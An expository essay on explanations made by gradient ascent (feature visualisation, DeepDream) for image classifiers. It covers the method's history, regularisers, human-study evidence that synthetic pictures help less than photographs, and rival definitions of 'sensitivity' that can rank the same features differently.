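# Defining sensitivity and robustness for explanations made by gradient ascent

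## What is an explanation made by gradient ascent, and what is it said to show?

An explanation made by gradient ascent is a picture of what some part of a neural network responds to. To make one, a computer alters an image's pixels in small steps, choosing each step so that the part responds more strongly. The network itself does not change. The technique dates from 2009, and its names include activation maximisation, feature visualisation and, in one popular form, DeepDream. Researchers apply it mostly to networks that classify images. They look at the finished picture, or at how it differs from the starting image, and draw conclusions about what the network has learned.

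### The ascent rule

An image network can be treated as a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, so a colour photograph 224 pixels square is a list of 150,528 numbers. The output f(x) is here a single number, the response of a *unit*. A unit may be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same small filter at every position in the image), a class score (the number a classifier computes for a class such as "ostrich" before it converts its scores into probabilities), or a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of that layer's neurons).

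For every input value there is a rate at which the response changes when that value changes and the others stay put. The list of these rates is the *input gradient*, written ∇f(x). Software obtains it with a single backward pass through the network, much as it does in training. The difference is that training moves the weights and holds the images fixed, whereas gradient ascent on the input holds the weights fixed and moves the image:

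x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇f(x(t))

Here η is the step size and t counts the steps. The *displacement* x(K) − x(0) is the total change made by the ascent after K steps. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) defines its explanation as this displacement.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂² illustrates the rule. Its input gradient is (2, 2x₂), and the ascent starts from (0, 0.8) with a step size of 0.25.

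| Step | Input (x₁, x₂) | Response | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | (2, 1.6) |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.2) | 2.44 | (2, 2.4) |
| 2 | (1.0, 1.8) | 5.24 | (2, 3.6) |
| 3 | (1.5, 2.7) | 10.29 | (2, 5.4) |

The displacement is (1.5, 1.9). At the starting point the response depended more steeply on x₁, so the first step moved x₁ further. Two steps later x₂ had moved further in total, because the response depends more steeply on x₂ as x₂ grows. The rule doesn't end this climb either, so in practice people stop after a set number of steps or limit the overall size of the input.

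### Noise, photographs and heatmaps

The result explains different things depending on where the ascent begins. An ascent from random noise is not tied to a particular input, so people read its end point as a general picture of what a unit, such as a "banana" score or a mid-level channel, responds to across photographs. Such runs are long, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps for each picture in *Feature Visualization*.

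Gradient ascent from a real photograph shows how that particular image would have to change for the unit to respond more strongly. Most of the final picture was already in the photograph, so it is natural to inspect the difference between the two images. These runs can be very short; Satkiewicz and colleagues use between three and ten steps.

Heatmaps serve a related purpose and are easy to confuse with both. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the input gradient of a class score once, at the photograph itself, and map the absolute value of the rate at each pixel (the largest of the three, for a colour image). They start from a linear score, a weighted sum of pixel values in which the size of each weight measures how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and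 the input gradient supplies the weights. A large value then marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call the same object a sensitivity map. They also found that a few pixels have rates so far above the rest that the map can come out almost entirely black unless one caps the extremes.

A heatmap marks regions of the input without changing it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which develops a regularised ascent from photographs, objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model responds to, but not what it detects there. Heatmaps and gradient ascent are still closely related. Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, describe moving from a heatmap to an ascent by multiplying the gradient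 by a scaling factor, adding it to the image, feeding the image back in, and repeating. Apart from its use of absolute values, a gradient heatmap shows the first step of an ascent without applying it to the image.

### From 2009 to the present

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Researchers could already display a network's first-layer weights as small images and wanted something comparable for the layers above. Erhan and colleagues proposed searching for the input of fixed overall size that makes a unit respond most. For a first-layer unit, this recovers the weights. For higher units, they started from random pixels and climbed the gradient until the response hardly grew, rescaling the image after every step to the average size of a training example.

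Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, with nine random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the response of a third-layer unit is generally an irregular function. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer settled on a single optimum, and they suspected that the method had worked before because the smaller images were so simple.

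Simonyan and colleagues extended gradient ascent to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and added a penalty on large pixel values. They raised the class score rather than the class probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and the ascent might then mostly make the image look less like those classes.

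DeepDream dates from June 2015, when the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*, which included images made from noise and images made from photographs. When they started from noise and optimized for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells appeared with a muscular arm attached, probably because the network had never seen one without an arm holding it. This is still a good example of how the method can help someone check a model. For photographs, they chose a whole layer instead of a class and amplified whatever it already responded to. Each pass made a cloud that looked slightly like a bird look more like one, which strengthened the layer's response on the next pass, until a detailed bird appeared.

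Olah and colleagues then turned a collection of tricks into a standard procedure, and argued for it over searching a dataset for images that excite the unit. Photographs contain much that merely accompanies whatever the unit responds to. Optimisation, they argued, separates what causes the response from what only correlates with it. The dumbbells are an awkward case for that argument, since the arm is also a correlate, but the network had apparently learned the correlation, so the picture accurately reflected what the network had learned.

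The method is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run the same update for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a sequence of patches. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to directions picked out by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few active elements. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, use it to study the brain, with the predicted responses of small volumes of human visual cortex as the "units". According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), it takes less computation than testing every unit against a large image collection. For the directions that sparse autoencoders find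 in vision models, however, a common practice is instead to retrieve the images or image regions that excite them most, according to *From Activation to Intervention* (2026).

### Adversarial examples and the need for regularisers

Nothing in the ascent rule keeps the image meaningful to a person. If the ascent starts from a photograph of a panda and raises the score of another class in small steps, the resulting image usually still looks like the same panda, but the network classifies it as something else. Such an image is an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a model give the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first ones by maximising the network's prediction error instead of a class score. *Adversarial training* means generating such inputs during training and teaching the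 network to classify them correctly. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that similar procedures produce adversarial examples and explanations, and they use their own method for both.

An invisible change to an image can move a response a long way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this mainly to the linear character of neural networks, and simple arithmetic shows why linearity could be enough. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount increases the response by 15, though no single pixel changes enough for anyone to notice.

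This is a serious nuisance for someone who wants an explanation. Olah and colleagues report that plain ascent from noise produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, a kind of static to which the network responds strongly. They did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but traced an important part of them to layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Accentuation* reports that earlier attempts to start from photographs, on ordinary networks, either covered the whole image in hallucinated detail when the ascent was unconstrained or made no visible change when it was kept close to the original.

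Practitioners therefore add *regularisers*, terms or operations that steer the ascent towards images with a more natural structure. A total variation penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring at each step has a similar effect. Jitter shifts the image at random by a few pixels before each step, usually along with small rotations and changes of scale, so that only patterns that persist despite these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues jittered by up to 16 pixels and rotated by up to 5 degrees. They also ran the ascent on the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. A stronger regulariser restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce.

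These techniques all improve the pictures but limit what they can be evidence of. Smoothness penalties suppress real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues admit that, with a generative model, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce external biases. The change to frequency components is perhaps the most troubling, because it radically alters the direction of steepest ascent while leaving the unit and its response unchanged. This happens because the direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the distance between two images.

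### The claim under examination

People usually justify trusting these pictures by appealing to sensitivity. Mordvintsev and colleagues say that lower layers produce strokes and ornaments because those layers "are sensitive to basic features such as edges and their orientations". Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) doubt that the method is reliable, but in *Don't trust your eyes* they also describe its aim as explaining "the general sensitivity of a unit". The idea is most explicit in *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, which treats interpretability as finding the features to which a network is sensitive or indifferent. Its method runs gradient ascent on an input image and plots how features evolve, to judge whether the network is sensitive or robust to a given feature. The test case is a network that outlines tumours in CT scans of the liver.

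The claim is that gradient ascent mainly changes the features the model is most sensitive to, so the change explains the model. This combines three assertions, about the model, the path of the ascent and the viewer, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The claim about the model is that some features matter more than others to the unit's response, and it should be possible to define this without mentioning the ascent. To do so, we must decide what counts as a feature: an input value, a direction in input space, or a learned concept such as "beak". We must also decide where to measure. In the two-input example, the response is more sensitive to x₁ at the start and to x₂ at the end, and each ranking is correct at the point where it is measured.

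Given a ranking of features, the displacement must still fall mainly on the highest-ranked ones. In a single plain step with input values as the features, it does so by construction, because each value moves in proportion to its rate. Over many steps, the rates change. In the example, after three steps most of the displacement was on the input value that initially ranked second, and a regulariser would alter the path further.

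Someone then has to look at the result and draw the right conclusion. A viewer may learn nothing from an adversarial change, even one that falls on what the model is most sensitive to, because the viewer cannot see it. Visible changes can also mislead. *Feature Accentuation* describes how viewers may be tempted to infer that the feature is present in the original image wherever the image has changed. It then takes a photograph of an iguana and raises the class scores that the photograph suppresses most, including "school bus". The picture changes a great deal, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model had detected something bus-like in the iguana, when it had not. An image would not change at all if it already excited the unit as much as any nearby image could, however plainly it contained the feature.

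## Why is a convincing picture not enough?

A feature visualisation that looks like a dog's eye is weak evidence that the unit responds to dogs' eyes, though it may well do so. Researchers refined the technique largely by judging which settings gave the best-looking images, so a picture may be clear because of the settings. A more demanding test is whether the picture helps a person predict how the unit will respond to a new image. In such tests, run since 2021, the pictures have on the whole helped people no more than ordinary photographs do, and often less.

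### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested Olah and colleagues' argument that optimised pictures isolate causes better than photographs do. Someone who knows the cause of a response should be able to predict the effect of removing it. If a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than the whole face, covering the eye should lower the response far more than covering an ear.

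The researchers took photographs that strongly excite a unit of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. They placed the square where it left the unit's response lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants studied nine reference images for the unit and then chose the copy that they thought would excite it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each crowd worker saw only one kind of reference image, and two of the researchers also took the test under every condition.

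| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures made by gradient ascent | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that strongly excite the unit | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic pictures | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The margins of error are three to five percentage points. The synthetic pictures helped, since crowd workers who saw no references did significantly worse than every other group. But photographs helped just as much, and the synthetic pictures were supposed to improve on them. Even the gain over no references is modest. A person who ignores the unit and always picks the copy in which the main object is less covered would be right 63% of the time. People who saw synthetic pictures also agreed with one another less than people who saw photographs,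 scoring 0.14 against 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size may not fit the part of the image that matters. Accuracy also varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. So the experiment is good evidence that these pictures have no special advantage in showing causes, at least in this network, but it is not evidence that they contain no information.

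### Nine models, one of them adversarially trained

Inception-V1 was already old by then, and better networks might have had clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. They used a different task, in which participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excited the unit and one that drove its response far in the other direction. Participants had to pick the one that excited the unit, using reference images for both extremes.

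With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. Synthetic pictures were less helpful in every model for which the researchers made them. They made none for the two vision transformers because they found no generally accepted way to do so. The researchers tuned the ascent until each synthetic picture excited its unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. A picture can therefore excite a unit that strongly and still be less useful than photographs for understanding it.

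One of the nine models was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Earlier work had suggested that adversarial training gives cleaner visualisations because it leaves fewer directions in which an invisible change to the image greatly changes the response. The experiment partly confirmed this. Participants did significantly better with synthetic pictures from this network than with ones from the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with ones from any other model except GoogLeNet. Photographs still helped participants far more than the synthetic pictures did.

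The scores also depended on the task being easy. The researchers repeated the test for two models, replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. When people had synthetic pictures as references, their accuracy fell close to chance. What they had learned from those pictures applied to the most extreme images but hardly at all to slightly less extreme ones.

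Participants also rated their confidence. More confident answers were more often correct for almost all the models when participants saw photographs, but for at most two models when they saw synthetic pictures. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that a convincing picture is not enough, because for most models, people's confidence that they had understood a synthetic picture didn't indicate whether they had.

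Klein, Wichmann and Brendel (2023) had participants match five sets of natural images, in a task designed to give an upper bound on what visualisations can convey. The paper's conclusion is its title, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

### Later studies and the choice of unit

Later work complicates the results of these experiments, which used the models and methods of their time. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, and then no one picture can describe it well. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with learned directions in a layer. In three experiments with 481 participants, people found it easier to recognise a common pattern in the photographs that excite a direction than in those that excite a neuron, and the advantage grew in deeper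 layers. Participants saw only photographs, so the experiments did not directly test synthetic pictures. Still, a picture of a neuron may score low partly because the neuron itself responds to unrelated patterns.

The two-choice task is also flawed, because a participant can succeed by working out what the unit does not respond to, without knowing what it does respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. When the 2023 results are measured from these baselines, the order of the two networks reverses. The control used photographs, but participants shown synthetic pictures in the same task probably used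 the same shortcut. If so, the 2023 accuracies overstate what people learned from those pictures.

In their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice task. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. They always saw a synthetic picture together with nine photographs and heatmaps, so the results do not isolate the picture's contribution. Of the six vision transformers in the study, people who described features were, on average, most confident about DINOv2's, but DINOv2 ranked last for clicks in the right place and for agreement between descriptions.

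MACO, a newer form of gradient ascent, fixes the strength of each frequency component in an image at the value typical of photographs and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the occlusion task that used MACO on output units of three networks and again included a group that saw no pictures.

### How the network handles the picture

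The human studies test the picture and the viewer together. We can also test the picture without a viewer by feeding it back into the network.

The simplest test is to make a picture for a class and see how the network classifies it. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer did this with five networks in *VITAL* (2025). ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 21% of the pictures made by ascent on frequency components and 29% of those made with MACO. Across the five networks, the figures for these methods ranged from 9% to 66%. The pictures were made to raise one class's score, but nothing in the ascent prevents other class scores from rising further. Conversely, ResNet-50 correctly classified every picture made with DeepInversion, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in that method's pictures of dogs.

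Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity inside the network, layer by layer. Visualisations are supposed to explain how a network processes natural images. A good "cat" visualisation should therefore excite many of the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the "cat" score. For each layer of Inception-V1, they computed three average similarities between patterns of activity, using rank correlation:

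- between two photographs of the same class, S(same);
- between photographs of different classes, S(different);
- between a class visualisation and photographs of that class, S(vis).

They then put the result on a common scale:

path similarity = (S(vis) − S(different)) / (S(same) − S(different))

A path similarity of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if in some layer the photographs have a similarity of 0.50 within the class and 0.30 between classes, and the visualisation has a similarity of 0.32 to photographs of its class, the path similarity is 0.1.

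Through the first two thirds of the layers, the measured similarity was close to 0. In many of these layers, a cat visualisation caused activity no more like that caused by cat photographs than pictures of flowers or pizza did. Similarity rose in the last third, but this offers limited reassurance because the ascent directly raises a unit in the last layer and so pushes nearby layers towards a typical pattern for the class. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

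Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation needn't share the colours and fine textures of photographs, which could explain the mismatch in the early layers. But the mismatch extends to middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Photographs of a class also share backgrounds, which a picture of the causes alone would rightly leave out. That could explain a value somewhat below 1, but hardly one near 0.

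Failing the check counts against a method, but passing it does not establish that the method is trustworthy. An ordinary photograph of a cat would pass easily without showing which part of the cat matters to the unit. Whether failure matters also depends on the aim. If the aim is to explain how the network processes natural images, a picture that takes a different path through the network has failed. But if the aim is to find whichever possible input excites a unit most, the picture may be perfectly accurate, and the different path is part of the finding.

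Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

### The case for exploration

None of these researchers concludes that the pictures are useless. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other evidence such as real examples from a dataset. The dumbbells that came with an arm attached, for example, suggested a hypothesis that anyone could test on photographs of dumbbells with and without arms. This use is reasonable, because a misleading picture wastes some of the explorer's time, while a good one may reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

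Current work often draws only modest conclusions from these pictures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes pictures made for directions in a layer that are meant to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It notes that the pictures can be hard to interpret, and takes their exaggerated features as a sign of "a degree of alignment" between the direction and the concept.

Adding real examples is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps. The mixed condition in the 2021 experiment combined both kinds of image and gave the same 67% as either kind alone. Geirhos and colleagues add that someone can manipulate the real examples too.

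It is also easy to slip from using a picture to suggest features worth testing, which is exploratory, into using it as the test. For example, someone might run gradient ascent on a liver scan and conclude from the changes that the network is robust to some feature. The claim that gradient ascent mainly changes the features a model is most sensitive to also goes beyond exploration, so it can't be defended as exploratory.

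### What a definition would add

If a picture comes out as static, the ascent may have missed the features that the unit depends on. Or the unit may depend on patterns that look like noise to people, in which case the picture is accurate and the viewer is disappointed with the model. A stronger regulariser may fix the first problem, but in the second case it would hide the patterns that the picture ought to show.

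Human studies cannot distinguish the two cases, because participants would do badly in both. Pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people more than pictures from ordinary models, although the method was the same, so the ordinary models may be partly to blame. But adversarial training may simply make the ascent less likely to go wrong.

We could check the picture by measuring what the unit is sensitive to without using gradient ascent, but we lack a definition of sensitivity. For example, suppose a unit's response is 2a + 10b, where a is the strength of a beak-like pattern in the image and b is the strength of a separate, static-like pattern. Both are scaled so that increasing either by 1 changes the pixels by the same total amount. Suppose also that a varies a great deal across photographs, while b hardly varies.

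| | Beak-like pattern | Static-like pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Change in response per unit of the pattern | 2 | 10 |
| Typical variation across photographs | 3 | 0.1 |
| Typical effect on the response across photographs | 6 | 1 |
| Share of the squared displacement | 4% | 96% |

Gradient ascent changes the image in proportion to the rates, 2 for the beak and 10 for the static, so almost all of the change is static. The picture is right if sensitivity means the change in response per unit of change in the image, because the static is then five times as important as the beak. But if sensitivity means how much the response varies with a feature across photographs, the beak is six times as important as the static, and the picture mostly leaves it out. People who agree on all the facts about this unit can therefore still disagree about whether the explanation succeeded.

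Once people agree on a definition, the experiment is straightforward. They would choose a list of features, a set of inputs and a size of change. They would alter each feature directly, record how the response changes, rank the features, and measure how much of the displacement falls on the top-ranked ones. If most of it falls on features near the bottom, the method is at fault. If it falls on the top features and people still cannot read the picture, the method has worked, and they need to change the model or find a better way to display the result.

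Without a definition, researchers tend to judge a picture by whether it looks as expected. In one part of the user study in *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe pictures in their own words, then scored each description by its similarity to the class name. *VITAL*'s pictures scored much higher than the others. Its method makes the network activity produced by a picture match that produced by real images from the class, which is a sensible way to get recognisable pictures. But if a network partly relies on an arm to recognise dumbbells, a faithful picture would include the arm, and a viewer who mentioned it might well score lower than one who saw a plain dumbbell. Görgün and colleagues write that the field still lacks clearly defined metrics.

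A mathematical guarantee needs a precise definition even more than an experiment does. Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about how little can be learned about a unit's overall behaviour from its extremes, and they ask for future work with theoretical guarantees. Nobody can prove or refute that gradient ascent changes "the features the model is most sensitive to" until that phrase has a fixed meaning. If sensitivity were defined by how far the ascent moves each feature, the claim would be true of every network, including one whose pictures mislead everybody who sees them.

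## What could "the features the model is most sensitive to" mean?

A model is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature changes the model's response a lot. This definition doesn't specify which changes to consider, how large they should be, or whether to measure sensitivity at one image or across many. Researchers have made different choices, which can produce opposite rankings of the same features.

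### Five definitions

The most familiar measure is the size of a partial derivative. The sensitivity of the response f to input value i at an image x is

s_i(x) = |∂f/∂x_i|

A gradient heatmap displays this derivative, which describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014), a survey of sensitivity analysis for computer models in general, calls this dependence on the chosen point a deficiency. The derivative is also zero for a unit whose response has levelled off, even if a moderate change to the image would switch the unit off.

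A feature can also be a direction, meaning a pattern of changes to many pixels at once. For a direction v of length 1, the natural measure is the response to a unit step:

s_v(x) = |f(x + v) − f(x)|

If f is linear, this equals |∇f(x) · v|. Otherwise, |∇f(x) · v| is only the rate at the start of the step. But of the infinitely many possible directions, the input gradient always has the highest rate. If every direction counts as a feature, the first step of an ascent moves entirely along the most sensitive feature for any network. So someone has to choose which directions count as features before looking at the gradient.

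When the target is a whole layer, it has several outputs, and the rates form a table called the Jacobian, J, with one row per output. The most sensitive direction is the v of length 1 that makes Jv longest, known as the top singular vector. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, use it to find the small change that most disturbs a network whose output is an image, such as one that colours grey photographs. This measure ignores which outputs change and whether they rise or fall.

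It also differs from DeepDream's objective, which is the sum of the squared responses in a layer. The gradient of that sum weights each output by its current response. Suppose a layer has two outputs whose current responses are 1 and 6. The first output rises by 3 per unit of x₁, and the second rises by 1 per unit of x₂. The layer as a whole is most sensitive to x₁, but the ascent direction is (3, 6), which moves x₂ twice as far as x₁.

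Instead of rates, one can ask for the largest change in the response within a fixed distance r when only a set S of input values may change:

s_S(x, r) = max |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, where ‖δ‖ ≤ r and δ is zero outside S

This catches some effects that derivatives miss. If f = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 0, both derivatives are 0, but raising both inputs to 1 raises the response to 1. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) instead look for the smallest change confined to S that alters the predicted class. The smaller this change is, the more sensitive the model is to S. They wanted to avoid "removing" pixels by setting them to a reference value, which is the usual practice. If the reference is black, for example, bright pixels look important and a dark dog may not.

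Nobody can compute this measure exactly for a modern network in reasonable time. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with a standard adversarial attack, which may overstate the distance needed. The attack also follows gradients step by step, so if we used it to check an explanation made by gradient ascent, both might miss the same things. Comparing sets also requires care, because adding pixels to S can never lower its score.

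All four of these measures describe a single image. For a general claim about a unit, one can average over the data:

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

Squaring prevents positive and negative rates from cancelling. Kucherenko and Iooss show that, for independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of the response's variance that involves input i is at most ν_i / (π²V), where V is the total variance. An input with a small enough ν_i therefore accounts for little of the variance, but a large ν_i doesn't show that an input accounts for much of it. For example, f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20πx₂) is a steady slope plus a small, fast ripple. The average squared derivative is about 20 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, yet x₁ accounts for 94% of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that ranking inputs by ν_i and by share of variance can give very different results for highly non-linear models. The theorem also requires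 independent inputs, as *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) notes, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

The function from the opening example, f = 2x₁ + x₂², shows how much the choice matters even with two inputs. The first three rows give measurements at the starting point, (0, 0.8).

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
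| Size of the partial derivative | 2 | 1.6 | x₁ |
| Largest change within distance 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | x₁ |
| Largest change within distance 1 | 2 | 2.6 | x₂ |
| Average squared derivative, data with x₂ spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 4 | 1.3 | x₁ |
| Average squared derivative, data with x₂ spread evenly from 0 to 3 | 4 | 12 | x₂ |

All of these rows are valid. The first suits questions about tiny changes to one image. For questions about a unit's behaviour across photographs, something like the last two is better, with the photographs specified.

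### The ranking depends on how distance is measured

Each definition assumes a way to compare the sizes of changes to different features. Pixels all use the same brightness scale, but equal changes on that scale are not equally visible to a person or equally common in photographs. The standard way of making feature visualisations also runs the ascent on variables other than pixel values.

Suppose the image is x = Az, where z is another list of numbers and A is a fixed matrix, and suppose the ascent changes z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇f(x), so one step changes z by ηAᵀ∇f(x). The image then moves by A times that amount:

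Δx = η AAᵀ∇f(x)

The software uses the matrix A twice, once to compute the gradient with respect to z and again to turn the new z back into an image. Suppose the input gradient is (3, 1) and A is diag(1, 3), so one unit of z₂ moves x₂ by 3. Then AAᵀ is diag(1, 9), and the step in x is proportional to (3, 9). The response is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the ascent moves x₂ three times as far as x₁. Measured in z, the two sensitivities are equal, at 3 each.

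The same thing happens if we keep the pixels and change the rule for the length of a step. Balda and colleagues give formulas for the best small step under a whole family of such rules. For the gradient (3, 1), four rules give four different answers:

| What is limited | Direction of the step in x | Share of squared displacement on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance in x | (3, 1) | 90% |
| Ordinary distance in z | (1, 3) | 10% |
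| Largest change to any one value of x | (1, 1) | 50% |
| Sum of the absolute changes to x | (1, 0) | 100% |

The function and the starting point are the same in every row.

In practice, z is usually a list of Fourier coefficients, which give the strengths and positions of the wave patterns that add up to the image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the standard method as x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w), where F⁻¹ turns coefficients into pixels and w multiplies each coefficient by a weight that is larger for low frequencies. So A is F⁻¹ diag(w), and each step multiplies every frequency in the input gradient by w². If w is inversely proportional to frequency, which roughly matches photographs, this multiplier is a hundred times smaller for a pattern with ten times the frequency. Fine patterns therefore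 change much less, relative to coarse ones, than they would in pixel ascent, even though the unit may be just as sensitive to them.

These weights have a rationale. *Feature Visualization* recommends coordinates in which the data are uncorrelated and every frequency has equal energy. In the earlier example, a pixel ascent put 96% of the squared displacement on the static-like pattern. If we rescale each pattern by its typical variation across photographs, the sensitivities become 6 and 1, and more than 99.9% of the squared displacement goes to the beak-like pattern. Rescaling therefore suits people who care about variation across photographs, but it exaggerates the difference because the scale is applied twice.

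It also has a drawback. When A fully removes the correlations in the data, AAᵀ equals the data's covariance matrix. For a linear unit, the step is exactly the list of covariances between each pixel and the response, so a pixel that the unit ignores will change if it tends to vary with pixels that the unit uses. This is in tension with the argument that optimisation separates causes from correlates. The problem is limited because the Fourier weights capture only simple regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness, and not the tendency of dumbbells to appear with arms.

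Real pictures depart from the simple rule for two more reasons. First, *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step moves nearly every coordinate by the same amount, which largely erases the ranking. Second, Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, keeps the strength of every frequency fixed, however sensitive the unit is to that frequency.

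### Learned concepts as features

People usually want to know whether the model is sensitive to concepts such as beaks or towers, rather than to pixels or wave patterns. Sparse autoencoders offer one way to treat such concepts as features. An autoencoder finds directions w_k in a layer's activity h, each with a strength z_k, and each direction can serve as a concept if it corresponds to something recognisable. *From Activation to Intervention* defines the "directional sensitivity" of a target to direction k as the target's gradient with respect to h, multiplied by w_k. This is the earlier directional measure applied to a layer instead of to pixels.

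To choose which directions matter for a target, the same method ranks them by sensitivity times current strength, so that it picks directions that are both present in the image and influential. This ranking can differ from one based on sensitivity alone, because a target can be very sensitive to a concept that is absent from the image.

The work also shows why identifying a concept requires altering it. Two directions can be active on almost the same regions of the same photographs while representing different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To separate them, the method scales the strength of one direction, leaves the others unchanged, and decodes the result into an image. These decoded images are a modest supplement to photographs. In one test, an AI model guessed which of two new photographs excited a direction more. Given strongly and weakly exciting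 photographs of birds as evidence, it was right 73.0% of the time for directions from the vision model DINOv3, and adding the decoded images raised this to 74.8%. On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, adding them lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%.

*SALVE* measures sensitivity by suppressing a concept instead of taking a derivative. It weakens the final-layer weights that carry the concept until the class score, excluding its constant term, reaches zero. The suppression strength needed is called the critical threshold, and a low threshold means that the class relies heavily on the concept. Its "Tower" concept is often active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing this concept reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed it on churches, presumably because the network can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. A concept can therefore be strongly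 active for a class even if the model's decision is not sensitive to it.

Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. *SALVE* attributes this to a spurious negative correlation the network learned. The edit itself could also be the cause, because it weakens every weight the tower direction uses, including weights that other concepts share. In that case, the experiment did not hold the other concepts fixed.

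Finding the features a model is most sensitive to is as much a problem of definition as of technique. Suppose a church score is t + 4s, where t and s are the strengths of "tower" and "stained glass". How sensitive is the score to t?

- If we raise t by 1 and hold s fixed, the score rises by 1.
- If s typically rises by 0.8 in photographs when t rises by 1, and we let it do so, the score rises by 4.2.
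- If another autoencoder describes the same images by t and the total m = t + s, then raising t by 1 with m fixed lowers s by 1, and the score falls by 3.

All three calculations are correct. Sensitivity to a concept has no definite value, or even a definite sign, until we specify what happens to the other concepts.

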